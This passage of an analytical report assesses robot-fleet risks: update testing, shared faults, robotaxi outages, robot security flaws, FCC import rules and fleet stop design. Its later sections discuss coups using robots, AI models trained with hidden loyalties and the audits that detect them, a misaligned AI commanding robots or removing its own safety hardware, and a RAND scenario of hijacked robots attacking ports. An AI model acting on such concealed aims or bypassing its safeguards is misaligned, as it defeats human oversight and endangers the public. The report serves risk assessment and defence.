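The upper limits in the table use the same statistics as the injury counts, including the rule of three. They hold only if the test scenes resemble the ones the robots will meet. Running the same scene three times shows whether the robot behaves consistently, but reveals little about how it will behave in new scenes. If the robot has no severe failures in 1,000 different dangerous scenes, it could still fail severely every time in up to 0.3% of scene types. The company should therefore add new scenes before it adds repeats.

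Passing this test would not justify sending the robots into every home. Suppose each robot meets a dangerous scene once a month, so the whole fleet meets 120,000 a year. If just under 1 in 1,000 of those scenes ended in a severe outcome, there could be up to 120 a year. The independent layer would reduce that to about one if it caught 99% of them, but it can only catch dangers it can detect, which exclude scalds and poisonings. The company would therefore need to keep the robots away from boiling liquids and medicines or collect much more evidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without a severe outcome. If each trial takes five minutes, ten test robots working eight hours a day would need 312 days.

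Simulation can fill some of the gap. DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulations from one real scene, according to Infobae. A company can use such simulations to find scenes where the robot might fail, then repeat those scenes with real robots. Simulated tests without failures shouldn't count towards the pass mark until the company has shown that simulated failures match physical ones.

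The company should repeat the whole test plan after every update that could change the robot's decisions. This includes updates to a model on a remote server, which can change the robot's behaviour even when the software on the robot stays the same. Ten robots would take about nine working days to complete the 8,400 trials, so the company could repeat them even if it released updates monthly. Each time, outside testers should replace a fifth of the scenes, keep the new ones secret, and add a scene for every accident or near miss in the field.

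If the update passes, it should go to 1,000 robots for two weeks. They would spend 56,000 hours near people and, at the fall rate assumed earlier, fall about 28 times, so a doubling of that rate would be obvious. The company should also count how often the independent layer blocks a command, because blocked commands reveal bad decisions before anyone gets hurt. If either count rises clearly, the 1,000 robots return to the old version and the other 9,000 never receive the new one.

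## Checking who can command every robot at once

Sending an update to 1,000 robots before the other 9,000 protects the rest only if nobody can change their software by another route. A connected robot usually has several routes, and some reach the whole fleet within minutes. To judge a fleet's risk, an assessor has to find everyone who can make its robots move and count how many robots each of them can reach with one command.

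### Lines of command into a connected robot

A customer can give the example robot a task by voice, in an app or with a button, but can command only that robot. A remote operator takes over when the AI gets stuck and can control every movement, normally of one robot at a time. Both rely on servers that assign work, store settings and may run part of the AI. The rental company's servers can send one instruction to all 10,000 robots, and if the company bought the robots from a maker, the maker may still have access too. A remote update gives even more control because it replaces the software that interprets every other command.

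Suppliers are easier to overlook. A robot maker may buy its AI model from one company, its chips from another and its server space from a third. If the model runs on its supplier's servers, that supplier can change the behaviour of every robot that uses it, including robots from other makers. A government may be able to order any company under its jurisdiction to use whatever access the company has to robots, even those in another country.

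| Who sends the command | What it can change | Robots one command can reach | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | the task | 1 | seconds |
| Remote operator | every movement | 1 per session | seconds |
| Company's or maker's servers | tasks, settings, any AI that runs there | 10,000 | minutes |
| Remote update | all the software, perhaps including safety limits | 10,000 | a night |
| Supplier | the AI model, or parts with their own software | 10,000, plus other makers' robots | minutes to months |
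| Government | whatever the companies under its power can change | 10,000, plus other makers' robots | as long as an order takes |

An assessor can draw this map for a real fleet by starting at the motors and working outwards. The motor controllers take commands from the balance controller, which takes commands from the AI computer, which accepts messages from the network. For each computer, the assessor lists every system that can send it messages or replace its software, then everyone who can log in to those systems, until every branch ends in named people.

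The assessor can start with the maker's diagrams but should also send a harmless command, such as blinking a light, from each type of account and count how many robots respond. Blocking each connection on a few test robots shows what they do when that connection fails, and sometimes reveals an unlisted connection.

Suppose the map shows that eight engineers can each release an update alone, so a thief with any one of their accounts would control the whole fleet. If each account has a 1 in 100 chance of being stolen per year, the chance that at least one is stolen in a year is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%.

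### One shared fault instead of many separate ones

A common-cause failure is one fault or command that makes many robots fail at the same time. Suppose instead that each of the 10,000 robots independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous fault each year. The company can then expect one fault a year on average. About 37% of years would have none, and a year with more than six would come about once in 12,000 years.

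If one shared fault has that same yearly chance instead, the average stays the same, but the bad year brings 10,000 faults at once.

Real fleets have both separate and shared faults. Reliability engineers describe the mix with a beta factor, the share of each machine's failure risk that comes from a common cause. With a beta factor of 1%, the example fleet would have an average of 0.99 separate faults a year and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of 10,000 simultaneous faults. Most recorded accidents would therefore come from separate faults, even though the shared fault would determine the size of the worst event.

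If 10,000 robots run for a year without a dangerous fault, they provide 10,000 robot-years of evidence about faults that affect one robot at a time, but only one fleet-year of evidence about faults that all the robots share. If the company sends out 12 monthly updates and none causes a fleet-wide fault, the chance that the next one does could still be as high as 22%, at the same 95% confidence level as the injury limits. Adding robots doesn't lower that figure. The company has to test for shared faults deliberately by cutting the network, setting the clocks wrong, restarting every robot at once or sending all of them a corrupted map. Some of these tests need thousands of real or simulated robots, because a server that can handle ten robots may fail with 10,000.

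An insurer has a similar problem. If each fault costs $100,000, claims average $100,000 a year in both cases. With independent faults, $500,000 would cover the claims in all but about one year in 1,700. With a shared fault, the insurer needs access to $1 billion for a year that will probably never come. It can cap the policy instead, but then the injured people or the company must bear any losses above the cap. Insuring a second fleet doesn't spread the risk if both run the same software.

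Emergency services can handle one runaway robot without a special plan, but 10,000 would overwhelm them. If the company has 50 technicians and each needs half an hour to reach and secure a robot, securing all 10,000 takes 100 hours. Customers and firefighters therefore need a way to make a robot safe without waiting for the company.

### Robotaxis that stopped or gathered together

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights, and others in the middle of intersections. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests arrived together that some answers came late,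 and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

This could happen without a fault in any of the cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says the rule had worked in smaller outages. The power cut also disabled mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have lost contact with their remote staff. Waymo's account doesn't mention this. Axios warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block roads that emergency vehicles need during an earthquake, flood or fire.

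The example fleet could fail in the same way. It would need 52 people to approve its robots' requests, with about 17 on duty at a time. At 15 seconds per answer, those 17 could handle 68 requests a minute. If a regional power cut made 3,000 robots ask for help at once, the last would wait about 44 minutes, possibly while holding a hot pan.

In a larger stoppage, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, and police blamed a "system failure" (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*), so roughly a tenth of them stopped. Police reported no injuries. The doors opened, but some passengers didn't dare step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that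 some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

The plan for helping passengers failed too. One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten, according to the Chinese site FintecDaily (2026). Another said the system hung up each time he pressed the emergency button and that he called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered (ifeng, 2026). A help desk staffed for separate breakdowns will probably fail when many vehicles break down at once.

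Neither Baidu nor the government had publicly explained the cause by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Ifeng attributes the stoppage to a failure of Baidu's cloud system. FintecDaily cites an industry insider who thought the cars had probably stopped themselves after a safety self-check. Both could be true, since a server fault could trigger the same check in many cars. In that case, a precaution that makes sense for one car would have blocked roads across the city.

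The outage also affected companies whose cars had kept running. China suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles in April, so no company could add robotaxis or enter new cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. The Straits Times reports that permits resumed gradually after an industry-wide review ended in late June. Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan's outer districts by early August.

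Robots can also cause trouble by gathering in one place. In May 2026, people in northwest Atlanta complained about empty Waymos circling their cul-de-sacs, according to Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026). One resident counted 50 between six and seven in the morning. When someone blocked a street with a child-safety sign, the cars jammed while trying to turn around. Waymo said it had worked with a fleet partner to address the routing. Testing a single car would not have found the problem, because one empty car on a quiet street doesn't bother residents.

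These incidents were mild, but they suggest that a shared fault is much more likely than the 1 in 10,000 in the example. The few companies with driverless taxis have together operated them for very roughly 20 company-years, so three incidents would be about one every seven years for each company. Most such faults make cars stop or take a bad route. Only a small share would make a robot attack the people around it, though nobody has enough data to estimate that share.

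### Security flaws that reached many robots

On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. An attacker within short wireless range could take complete control of a robot through its set-up connection, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). That robot could then automatically take over other Unitree robots nearby. The attacker could also block software updates, preventing the maker from repairing the robot remotely.

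The two researchers first contacted Unitree in May and say it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon. IEEE Spectrum describes no attack on customers' robots, and the researchers published only a demonstration that restarts a robot. Still, Makris worried that police in Nottinghamshire were testing one of the affected four-legged models.

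How far such an infection spreads depends on where the robots are. Let R be the average number of other robots that each infected robot infects before someone repairs it. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one robot reaches 1 ÷ (1 − R) robots on average, including the first. When most robots are in separate homes, an R of 0.5 is plausible, and the average outbreak would then reach two robots. In a warehouse or at a trade fair, R could easily exceed 1, and the infection could then reach most of the robots present. The infection could also spread between homes if a company brings its rented humanoids to one depot for cleaning.

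In another case, the weakness was in the maker's servers, so the robots could be reached from anywhere. Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller, but when his app connected to DJI's servers, around 7,000 vacuums responded. Kumari's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* relays a report by The Verge that he could control many of them and see their camera pictures and floor maps. The encryption worked, but the servers failed to check which robots a customer was entitled to access.

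DJI found the problem in late January 2026 and sent out automatic fixes on 8 and 10 February, according to Dagens' *They paid $2,000 — then their robot vacuum could spy on them*. TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums* notes that at least two weaknesses remained after those updates. Still, most of the repair took days and required nothing from customers.

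If 10,000 humanoid robots relied on servers that were just as poorly secured, an intruder could control the robots' hands as well as their cameras in 10,000 buildings. The limits on each robot's speed and force would then be the main protection left.

### Robots from makers in another country

Besides any accidental flaws, a maker has access to its robots that it built in deliberately. Countries that import most of their robots worry that a foreign government could order the maker to use that access. Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids, so the concern in Washington is mainly about China.

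The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to approve most electronic devices before companies can import or sell them. Its Covered List names equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and equipment on the list can't get new approvals. On 22 December 2025, the FCC added essentially all foreign-produced drones and their critical components, as Mondaq reported. It added foreign-produced mobile robots on 28 July 2026. The FCC's notice (2026) quotes the agencies' warning that hostile actors could use data from the robots to "remotely commandeer" them.

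The rule covers connected ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station, have a sensor and can navigate or move at a distance from their operator. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026) gives the full definition, which excludes cars, drones, medical devices and fixed factory arms. Many robot vacuums and lawn mowers fall under the rule, and the example humanoid would too if it were foreign-produced. The agencies cited the Unitree flaw and the exposed vacuums, according to The National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

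The measure does little about robots already in the country. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), customers can keep their robots and shops can go on selling previously approved models. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that those robots may also receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029. Allowing updates is probably the right choice, because an immediate ban would have left flaws like Unitree's unrepaired, but it also means a maker could still use an update to change every robot.

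The rule also depends on where a robot is made, which is weak evidence of who can command it. A robot counts as domestic if it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of its component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. An American robot with servers as poorly secured as DJI's would pass. A foreign robot that runs offline would still fall under the rule unless it had no component capable of connecting to a network.

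Companies can apply for an exemption, which the Department of War grants. By late October, seven companies had received one, including South Korea's T-Robotics for all its automated guided vehicles, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). Applicants must describe their ownership and supply chain and present a plan to move production to the United States. According to the National Law Review, this is closer to a manufacturing commitment than a technical security audit. If the worry is remote control, an audit of servers, signing keys and update systems would address it more directly.

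The rule will also make things harder for American manufacturers. Founders say the 65% threshold is nearly impossible to meet at present, and some employees have reportedly flown parts from China in their luggage to keep working on prototypes, according to Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out*. But Agility Robotics and Nori Robotics welcome the protection from cheaper Chinese competitors.

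A separate FCC rule, in force since 13 October, bars new devices that contain certain chips or other logic-bearing parts from companies named on the Covered List. The FCC has already blocked two products with parts from a Huawei subsidiary, according to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). There is no central list of the companies whose parts trigger the ban, so a maker has to trace its own supply chain, much as an assessor traces lines of command.

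### Ways to reduce what one command can reach

Engineers can narrow or close most lines of command, but each method takes away something useful.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged updates | quick-acting faults in the whole fleet | faults that wait for a date or a rare event | security repairs arrive later |
| Updates only at a wired dock, with someone present | overnight changes to every robot | bad software that looks genuine | visits, or owners who never install repairs |
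| Two-party signing | misuse of one stolen key | faults both parties miss, and routes that skip the signature check | delay and a second team |
| Local operation without a network | commands from servers and remote operators | someone beside the robot, and faults already on board | no remote help or fast repair |
| Separate stop and command channels | a hijacked command system that also blocks the stop | forged stop orders | extra hardware, keys and staff |

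A staged update reveals a fault only if the fault shows up during the trial. If 1,000 robots run new software for two weeks, the trial covers 2,000 robot-weeks. A fault that occurs on average once in 500 robot-weeks has a 98% chance of appearing, but one that occurs once in 10,000 has only an 18% chance. A fault triggered only by a power cut may not appear at all, and an attacker can set malicious code to activate after the trial ends. The company also can't wait two weeks to fix a security hole that criminals already know about. It needs a faster way to release urgent repairs, which an attacker will try to use too.

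A wired dock adds little protection if the dock itself is online and passes on whatever it receives. It helps when a person has to bring the software to the dock or press a button there, so nobody can change 10,000 robots in one night. If a technician spends half an hour on each robot, monthly updates for all 10,000 take 60,000 hours a year, which is about 35 full-time jobs. Asking customers to press the button is far cheaper, but many will put it off.

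In two-party signing, the robot installs software only if two people have digitally signed it, each with their own secret key. If an update needs signatures from any two of the eight engineers, and key thefts are independent, the yearly chance that a thief can release an update falls from 7.7% to about 0.27%. But thefts often aren't independent, since one intruder in the company's network might get several keys. Keeping the second key at an outside testing body gives better protection, as long as its staff test the software before signing. Two-party signing doesn't protect against flaws like Unitree's, which let attackers run their own software without going through a normal update. Both signatures must also cover settings and any AI model on a remote server, or an attacker could change those instead.

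Running a robot locally removes the most routes for remote commands. TechRadar describes an engineer who stopped his iLife vacuum from sending data to its maker. The company then disabled it remotely, but he got it working again without the maker's servers. A humanoid needs far more computing power than a vacuum, so its best AI model may not fit on board. Its maker would also lose the fall counts it would use to detect a bad update. A compromise is to run ordinary tasks locally and let remote staff connect only when the customer opens a session, which closes automatically after, say, 20 minutes.

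None of these measures helps much if a remote update can also raise the speed and force limits in the robot's independent safety computer. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* calls for hardware to enforce such limits. If nobody can change the example robot's maximum hand speed remotely, a hijacker who controls all 10,000 robots can still move their hands only slowly.

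### Who may stop the whole fleet

A command that stops every robot at once protects the public when a shared fault appears, but it also gives an intruder a way to disable the fleet. If the channel that carries the command can do more than stop robots, an intruder might also use it to take control of them.

Whether the stop is worth having depends on how much harm it prevents and causes. Let L be the number of people a fleet-wide fault would injure if nobody stopped it, and S the number that stopping the fleet would injure. Let a be the yearly chance of such a fault and b the yearly chance of a false stop, whether by mistake or malice. The stop prevents a × (L − S) injuries a year and causes b × S, so it reduces injuries as long as

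b ÷ a < L ÷ S − 1

Suppose an unchecked fault would injure 1,000 people. If the robots kneel safely and a stop injures only two people, stopping is worthwhile as long as there are fewer than 499 false stops for every real fault. If many of the robots are lifting patients and a stop injures 200, that limit falls to 4. The first task is therefore to make stopping safer, for example by having the robot lower a patient or put down a hot pan before it kneels.

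A simple stop order is hard to misuse but can leave robots in bad places, as happened with the cars in Wuhan. In San Francisco, Waymo ordered its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. That was better for traffic, but it required a channel through which the company could direct where cars drive. Engineers can get some of both benefits by storing the safe manoeuvre on the robot in advance and sending only the signal to begin it. They have to test the manoeuvre in many situations because a stored safety manoeuvre can itself cause harm, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman while carrying one out.

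For the example fleet, the stop signal should go to a small receiver connected to the safety computer, with its own radio link and keys. The receiver accepts only one order, to set down any load and kneel. Someone who steals the stop keys can make robots kneel but can't steer them, and someone who takes over the command servers can't cancel the stop. Before a robot restarts, a person next to it must check it and press a button. A thief could keep sending the stop signal, so the customer also needs a way to make an individual robot ignore the signal for an hour, with a record of who used it.

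Dividing authority limits what one person can do. If ten duty officers can each stop the 1,000 robots in their own region, one stolen key can disable only a tenth of the fleet, and a single officer can still respond immediately to a fault in one city. Stopping all 10,000 robots takes all ten officers, which is slower, so the company should practise it. A public safety agency should also hold stop keys, because a company might hesitate to halt its own business, or its owners might be misusing the robots.

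The company also has to decide what a robot does when it loses contact. If every robot stops immediately, a network failure or a cheap radio jammer can halt the whole fleet, but if they all carry on, anyone who jams the signal can prevent a stop. A reasonable compromise is for the robot to finish a short task, refuse new ones, and kneel at a random moment within the next ten minutes, away from doors and stairs. A large red button on its back, wired to the safety computer, should work throughout, because the person standing next to the robot may be the first to notice a problem.

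## Judging the risk of robot forces under a few people or an AI

Digital signatures and stop keys protect a robot fleet from outsiders. They do much less when the danger comes from the person entitled to command the fleet, or from the AI that runs it. For example, a president could order his own robots to surround a parliament without having to steal a password.

### Why seizing power takes obedient people

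In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants wouldn't work for him, millions of people went on strike, and he gave up within five days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers into the National Assembly. The special-forces commander later testified that the president had told him to have lawmakers dragged out and that he hadn't carried out the order. The lawmakers voted to end martial law that night.

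Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar build on this kind of history in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Applied to robots, their argument has four steps:

1. Seizing a country by force and holding it takes the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, police and officials.
2. Those people can refuse, and the fear that they will refuse deters some leaders from trying.
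3. A robot carries out any order its software accepts, so it refuses only if someone built it to.
4. Each soldier or police officer a government replaces with a robot is therefore one fewer person who can refuse.

In a 2026 post, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, the founders of the safety laboratory Convergent Robotics, call the need for soldiers' support the "last check on a coup". They argue that with enough automation, the number of people who have to agree to a coup falls from thousands to a few at the top.

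Robots could quickly weaken the check that human commanders provide when they can refuse orders. Suppose a coup needs 20 unit commanders to obey, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If robots that always obey replace 15 of the units, only five commanders have to agree, and the chance rises to 59%. Real commanders watch one another, so refusals tend to come in groups, but a plotter still gains by having fewer people to win over.

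The second step is the most open to doubt, because leaders can often work around a refusal. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army group near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government replaced him and sent the troops in anyway. People's willingness to refuse is a real but unreliable check, so replacing soldiers with robots removes less protection than the argument implies. Robots could even add protection if they refused illegal orders more reliably than frightened conscripts do.

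### Building refusal into the machines

Davidson and his co-authors want governments to require that robots refuse illegal orders. A law-following system would reject such an order even from the head of state. This should stop the most blatant abuses, such as firing on a peaceful crowd, provided the robot's cameras and AI recognise the crowd as peaceful. It would be less effective against a leader who changes the law first, or who tells the robots that terrorists have occupied the parliament.

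People sometimes also refuse legal orders. On 9 November 1989 Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of a Berlin Wall crossing, opened it to the crowd without authorisation, which a robot guard built to follow East German law would not have done.

Another safeguard in their report is to divide control of military AI so that no one person or company holds all of it. How much this helps depends on how engineers divide it. Suppose a plotter has a 10% chance of winning over any one controller. If every robot needs approval from two independent controllers before it uses force, the plotter's chance falls to 1%. If five independent suppliers each control a fifth of the robots instead, the plotter has only a 0.9% chance of getting most of them, but a 41% chance of getting at least one fifth. If a fifth is enough for a coup, five suppliers are worse than one. Joint approval is the safer design, though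 it slows the robots down and works only if the same leader can't appoint both controllers.

Davidson and his co-authors worry most about hidden loyalties. A developer could train an AI to behave normally until a particular person asks for help, and if that AI later helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. They propose audits to detect such loyalties. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model without seeing its internal workings or training data, failed. Auditors of a robot force would therefore need the same access as the successful teams, and a determined plotter would probably hide a loyalty better than these researchers hid their model's aim.

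### Elon Musk's "robot army"

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has raised the question of who controls a robot fleet more openly than the head of any other robot maker. On an investor call on 22 October 2025, someone asked about the obstacles to bringing Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, to market. Musk described the difficulty of building its hands and its supply chain, then turned to his share of the votes at Tesla. According to AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), he asked whether shareholders could remove him after he had built "this enormous robot army". He said he wouldn't "feel comfortable building that robot army" without at least "a strong influence" over it, and added that he didn't mean control.

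According to Electrek (2025), he corrected himself in mid-thought, and "control" was closer to what he wanted. The transcript only partly supports this, because the control he first mentioned was over company votes. Shareholders were due to vote two weeks later on a pay package that could increase his stake. Near the end of the call, he said he wanted a share of the votes roughly in the mid-20s percent, "but not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane". He said nothing about soldiers or weapons, and by "army" he probably meant a very large number of workers.

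Musk got his pay package, which rewards him for meeting goals that include selling at least a million robots (Mint, *Inside Elon Musk's Optimus robot project*). His share of the votes may grow further. The boards of Tesla and his rocket company SpaceX have formed committees to explore a merger that would dilute every shareholder except him (Dow, 2026, *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*). Tesla's chair said on 3 December that there was no agreement yet (Modern Robotics, 2026, *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*).

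This shows how little shareholder votes protect the public in an emergency, though it isn't evidence of a planned coup. Removing a chief executive takes days at best, while an instruction from a company's servers can reach every connected robot in minutes. In assessing Tesla's fleet, whether one executive can send a fleet-wide command without needing anyone else's approval matters more than whether Musk holds 20% or 25% of the votes.

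### What robot bodies would give an AI

An AI could also command the robots for its own purposes. Researchers call an AI misaligned when it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A misaligned AI that exists only as software has to work through people to act in the physical world. It can pay, deceive or threaten them, but any of them might become suspicious and report it.

An AI depends on people to keep it running. Data centres need electricity, cooling and new parts, and American electric utilities alone employ roughly 400,000 people. An AI that disabled human society would soon lose its power supply, so even a hostile one would have reason to keep people working.

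An AI's dependence on people restrains it, and capable robots would weaken that restraint. An AI that controlled them could act without persuading anyone, and many of the robots would already be inside warehouses, hospitals and homes. If robots could also do the work of electricians and technicians, the AI would no longer need people to maintain it.

Alt and colleagues add that a robot might physically remove its own safeguards. This seems the most practical of their concerns, because disconnecting a safety computer takes little more than a screwdriver and another robot. Engineers can make this harder by designing the motors to lose power when the case is opened. Shutting down a scattered fleet may also require visits to many buildings, which would take longer if the robots resisted.

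The founders' most extreme case is a rapidly growing machine economy in which robots build more robots, including copies of themselves. This is much further off. According to AlphaStreet, Musk told investors that no supply chain for humanoids existed and that production of Optimus would grow only as fast as the slowest of about 10,000 unique items. A self-copying fleet would have to run the assembly line and also the mines and chip factories needed to make those parts.

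In 2026, AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission in several cases. These cases make it more plausible that an AI could gain access to a robot company's servers, but they provide little evidence about whether an AI would try to take over a country.

The risks of a human coup and an AI takeover are also linked. A leader who replaces soldiers with robots has to trust the AI that runs them, and has dismissed many of the people who could have stopped that AI from taking over.

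### How large a robot force could be by 2030

Research firms forecast that about 60,000 humanoid robots will ship in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. If shipments grow by the same percentage every year, they multiply by 1.7 annually (the fourth root of 500,000 ÷ 60,000). That gives about 102,000 in 2027, 173,000 in 2028 and 294,000 in 2029, or roughly 1.1 million in total from 2026 through 2030.

The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty and roughly 700,000 police officers. China has about 2 million in its armed forces. The world's humanoids would therefore be about as numerous as the members of one large national army, though many of them will be small or worn out, and they won't all have the same owner.

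| Which robots count | Share kept | Robots left |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped from 2026 to 2030 | – | 1,130,000 |
| Still working at the end of 2030, if each lasts two years | 70% | 790,000 |
| Adult-sized | 40% | 320,000 |
| Strong and reliable enough to restrain a person or hold a doorway | 25% | 79,000 |
| Made by the largest maker | 30% | 24,000 |
| In the same country | 50% | 12,000 |

The shares for size and for the largest maker roughly match the 2025 figures from the International Federation of Robotics and IDC. The two-year life, the 25% and the 50% are guesses. The discount for wear is small because shipments grow so fast that most of the robots would be new. Strength and reliability matter more than wear. Mint reported in early 2026 that Tesla still built each Optimus by hand, struggled to make its hands dexterous and often had engineers operate it remotely in public. Remote operation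 also keeps the human check, because the operator can refuse.

Whether 12,000 robots would be enough depends on what someone wants them to do. A battalion has roughly 500 to 1,000 soldiers, and Davidson and his co-authors note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup succeeds when the plotters convince the rest of the army that they have already won, because officers on both sides want to avoid fighting each other. Twelve thousand robots could occupy a broadcasting centre and a parliament, but it is much less certain that the army would accept their owner as the winner, since officers might be less reluctant to shoot at machines than at fellow soldiers.

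The American military's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gives 20 troops or police per 1,000 residents as a common minimum. At that ratio, 12,000 robots could control a city of 600,000 if each were as useful as a soldier. Holding a country the size of Germany would take about 1.7 million.

Robots can work more hours than people, so comparing headcounts understates what they can do. Guarding a doorway around the clock takes about five police officers, because each works a 40-hour week and takes holidays. If a robot works for two hours and then charges for one, 1.5 robots can do the same job. In hours of guard duty, 12,000 robots would match 40,000 officers, enough for a city of 2 million. Under Bank of America's higher forecasts, there would be about 27,000 robots instead of 12,000. Even with both adjustments, one company's robots could not hold a large country in 2030, though they could outnumber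 the police in its capital.

### Repair crews, drones and the order of events

Robots still need people to charge and repair them, and those people can refuse, as soldiers can. But if one technician can look after 50 robots, a force of 12,000 needs only 240 technicians, and a plotter could choose that many for loyalty more easily than 12,000 soldiers. The robots also need a working electricity grid. This protects a country better against a long occupation than against a coup, because grid operators could leave the robots with flat batteries within hours, but a coup may be decided in one night.

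A stronger objection is that humanoids are a poor choice for the job. A would-be dictator could buy small drones far more cheaply, and armies already use them in huge numbers. Surveillance may matter even more. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people and used even more informers to watch a population of 16 million. AI that analyses phone records and camera footage could do much of that work without robots, and leaders could arrest opponents before a crowd formed. Alt and colleagues include surveillance in their warning. Counting only humanoids would understate how far machines can reduce a ruler's dependence on people.

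Large robot forces may also come after a seizure of power. Few people control enough factories and money to build millions of robots, and anyone who does might already dominate the country. Davidson and his co-authors consider a small group that uses advanced AI to build its own military force, but in that case the AI provides most of the group's power before the robots exist. On present forecasts, a seizure of power followed by the building of a robot force looks more likely than a coup by humanoids.

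After a seizure of power, robots could make it permanent. Kapp's coup failed partly because of a general strike. A government whose robots ran the ports, power stations and farms could survive such a strike, and would have less reason to keep ordinary people content. Alt and colleagues expect robot ownership to concentrate economic power because factories and service networks cost so much. Ordinary people could therefore lose bargaining power slowly and legally, without anyone ordering robots to use violence.

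### What would change the estimate

The chance that ground robots will be decisive in a seizure of power in a large country by the end of 2030 is probably well under 1%. This judgement is based on the headcounts and on the fact that most successful coups since 2020 have happened in countries that buy few humanoids. The risk could be much higher after 2030, because shipments growing 70% a year would multiply by 14 in five years.

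The estimate would rise most if an army or police force bought thousands of ground robots that work without individual operators, especially if they all took orders from one office. A presidential guard of even a few hundred such robots would be a warning sign. A single dominant maker would also increase the danger. According to Modern Robotics, Musk expects Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. If Tesla reached its goal of a million a year by 2030, it would ship twice as many robots as forecast for the whole industry.

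The risk estimate should fall if governments kept one operator per robot or required two independent bodies to approve any use of force. It should also fall if outside auditors repeatedly found hidden loyalties that other experts planted as a test. Evidence that most humanoids still worked as performers and guides in 2028 would lower it too.

The most useful number for judging the risk of an AI takeover is how many technicians are needed to keep 1,000 robots running. If it falls from 20 to one or two because robots have begun repairing each other, an AI would be much closer to not needing people. Researchers should also watch for any AI that tampers with a robot's safety hardware or tries to gain control of robots that nobody assigned to it.

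## Choosing limits for civilian robots

A regulator can limit how strong, fast and connected civilian robots are, even though it can't control who might misuse a fleet of them. A buyer can do the same by refusing capabilities that the job doesn't need. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, proposes a long list of such limits. The paper starts with what an attacker could do with hijacked robots.

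### What an attacker could do with hijacked robots

Vermeer and colleagues worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They accept that experts disagree about when it will arrive. Someone with AGI could hack many robots at once and control each of them skilfully, and a misaligned AI might do so on its own. They sort the possible results by attacker and scale in a threat table.

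| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | stalking or extorting a person or family | occasional assaults | one mass-casualty attack | – |
| Organised group | stalking or threatening rival groups | a series of assaults | a terror campaign | several mass-casualty attacks |
| Hostile state | threatening leaders, staff and their families | a continuing campaign of violence | an insurgency that uses robots | general warfare that uses robots |

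In their most detailed scenario, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other vehicles block the motorways and railways so that help can't get through. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of American container shipping.

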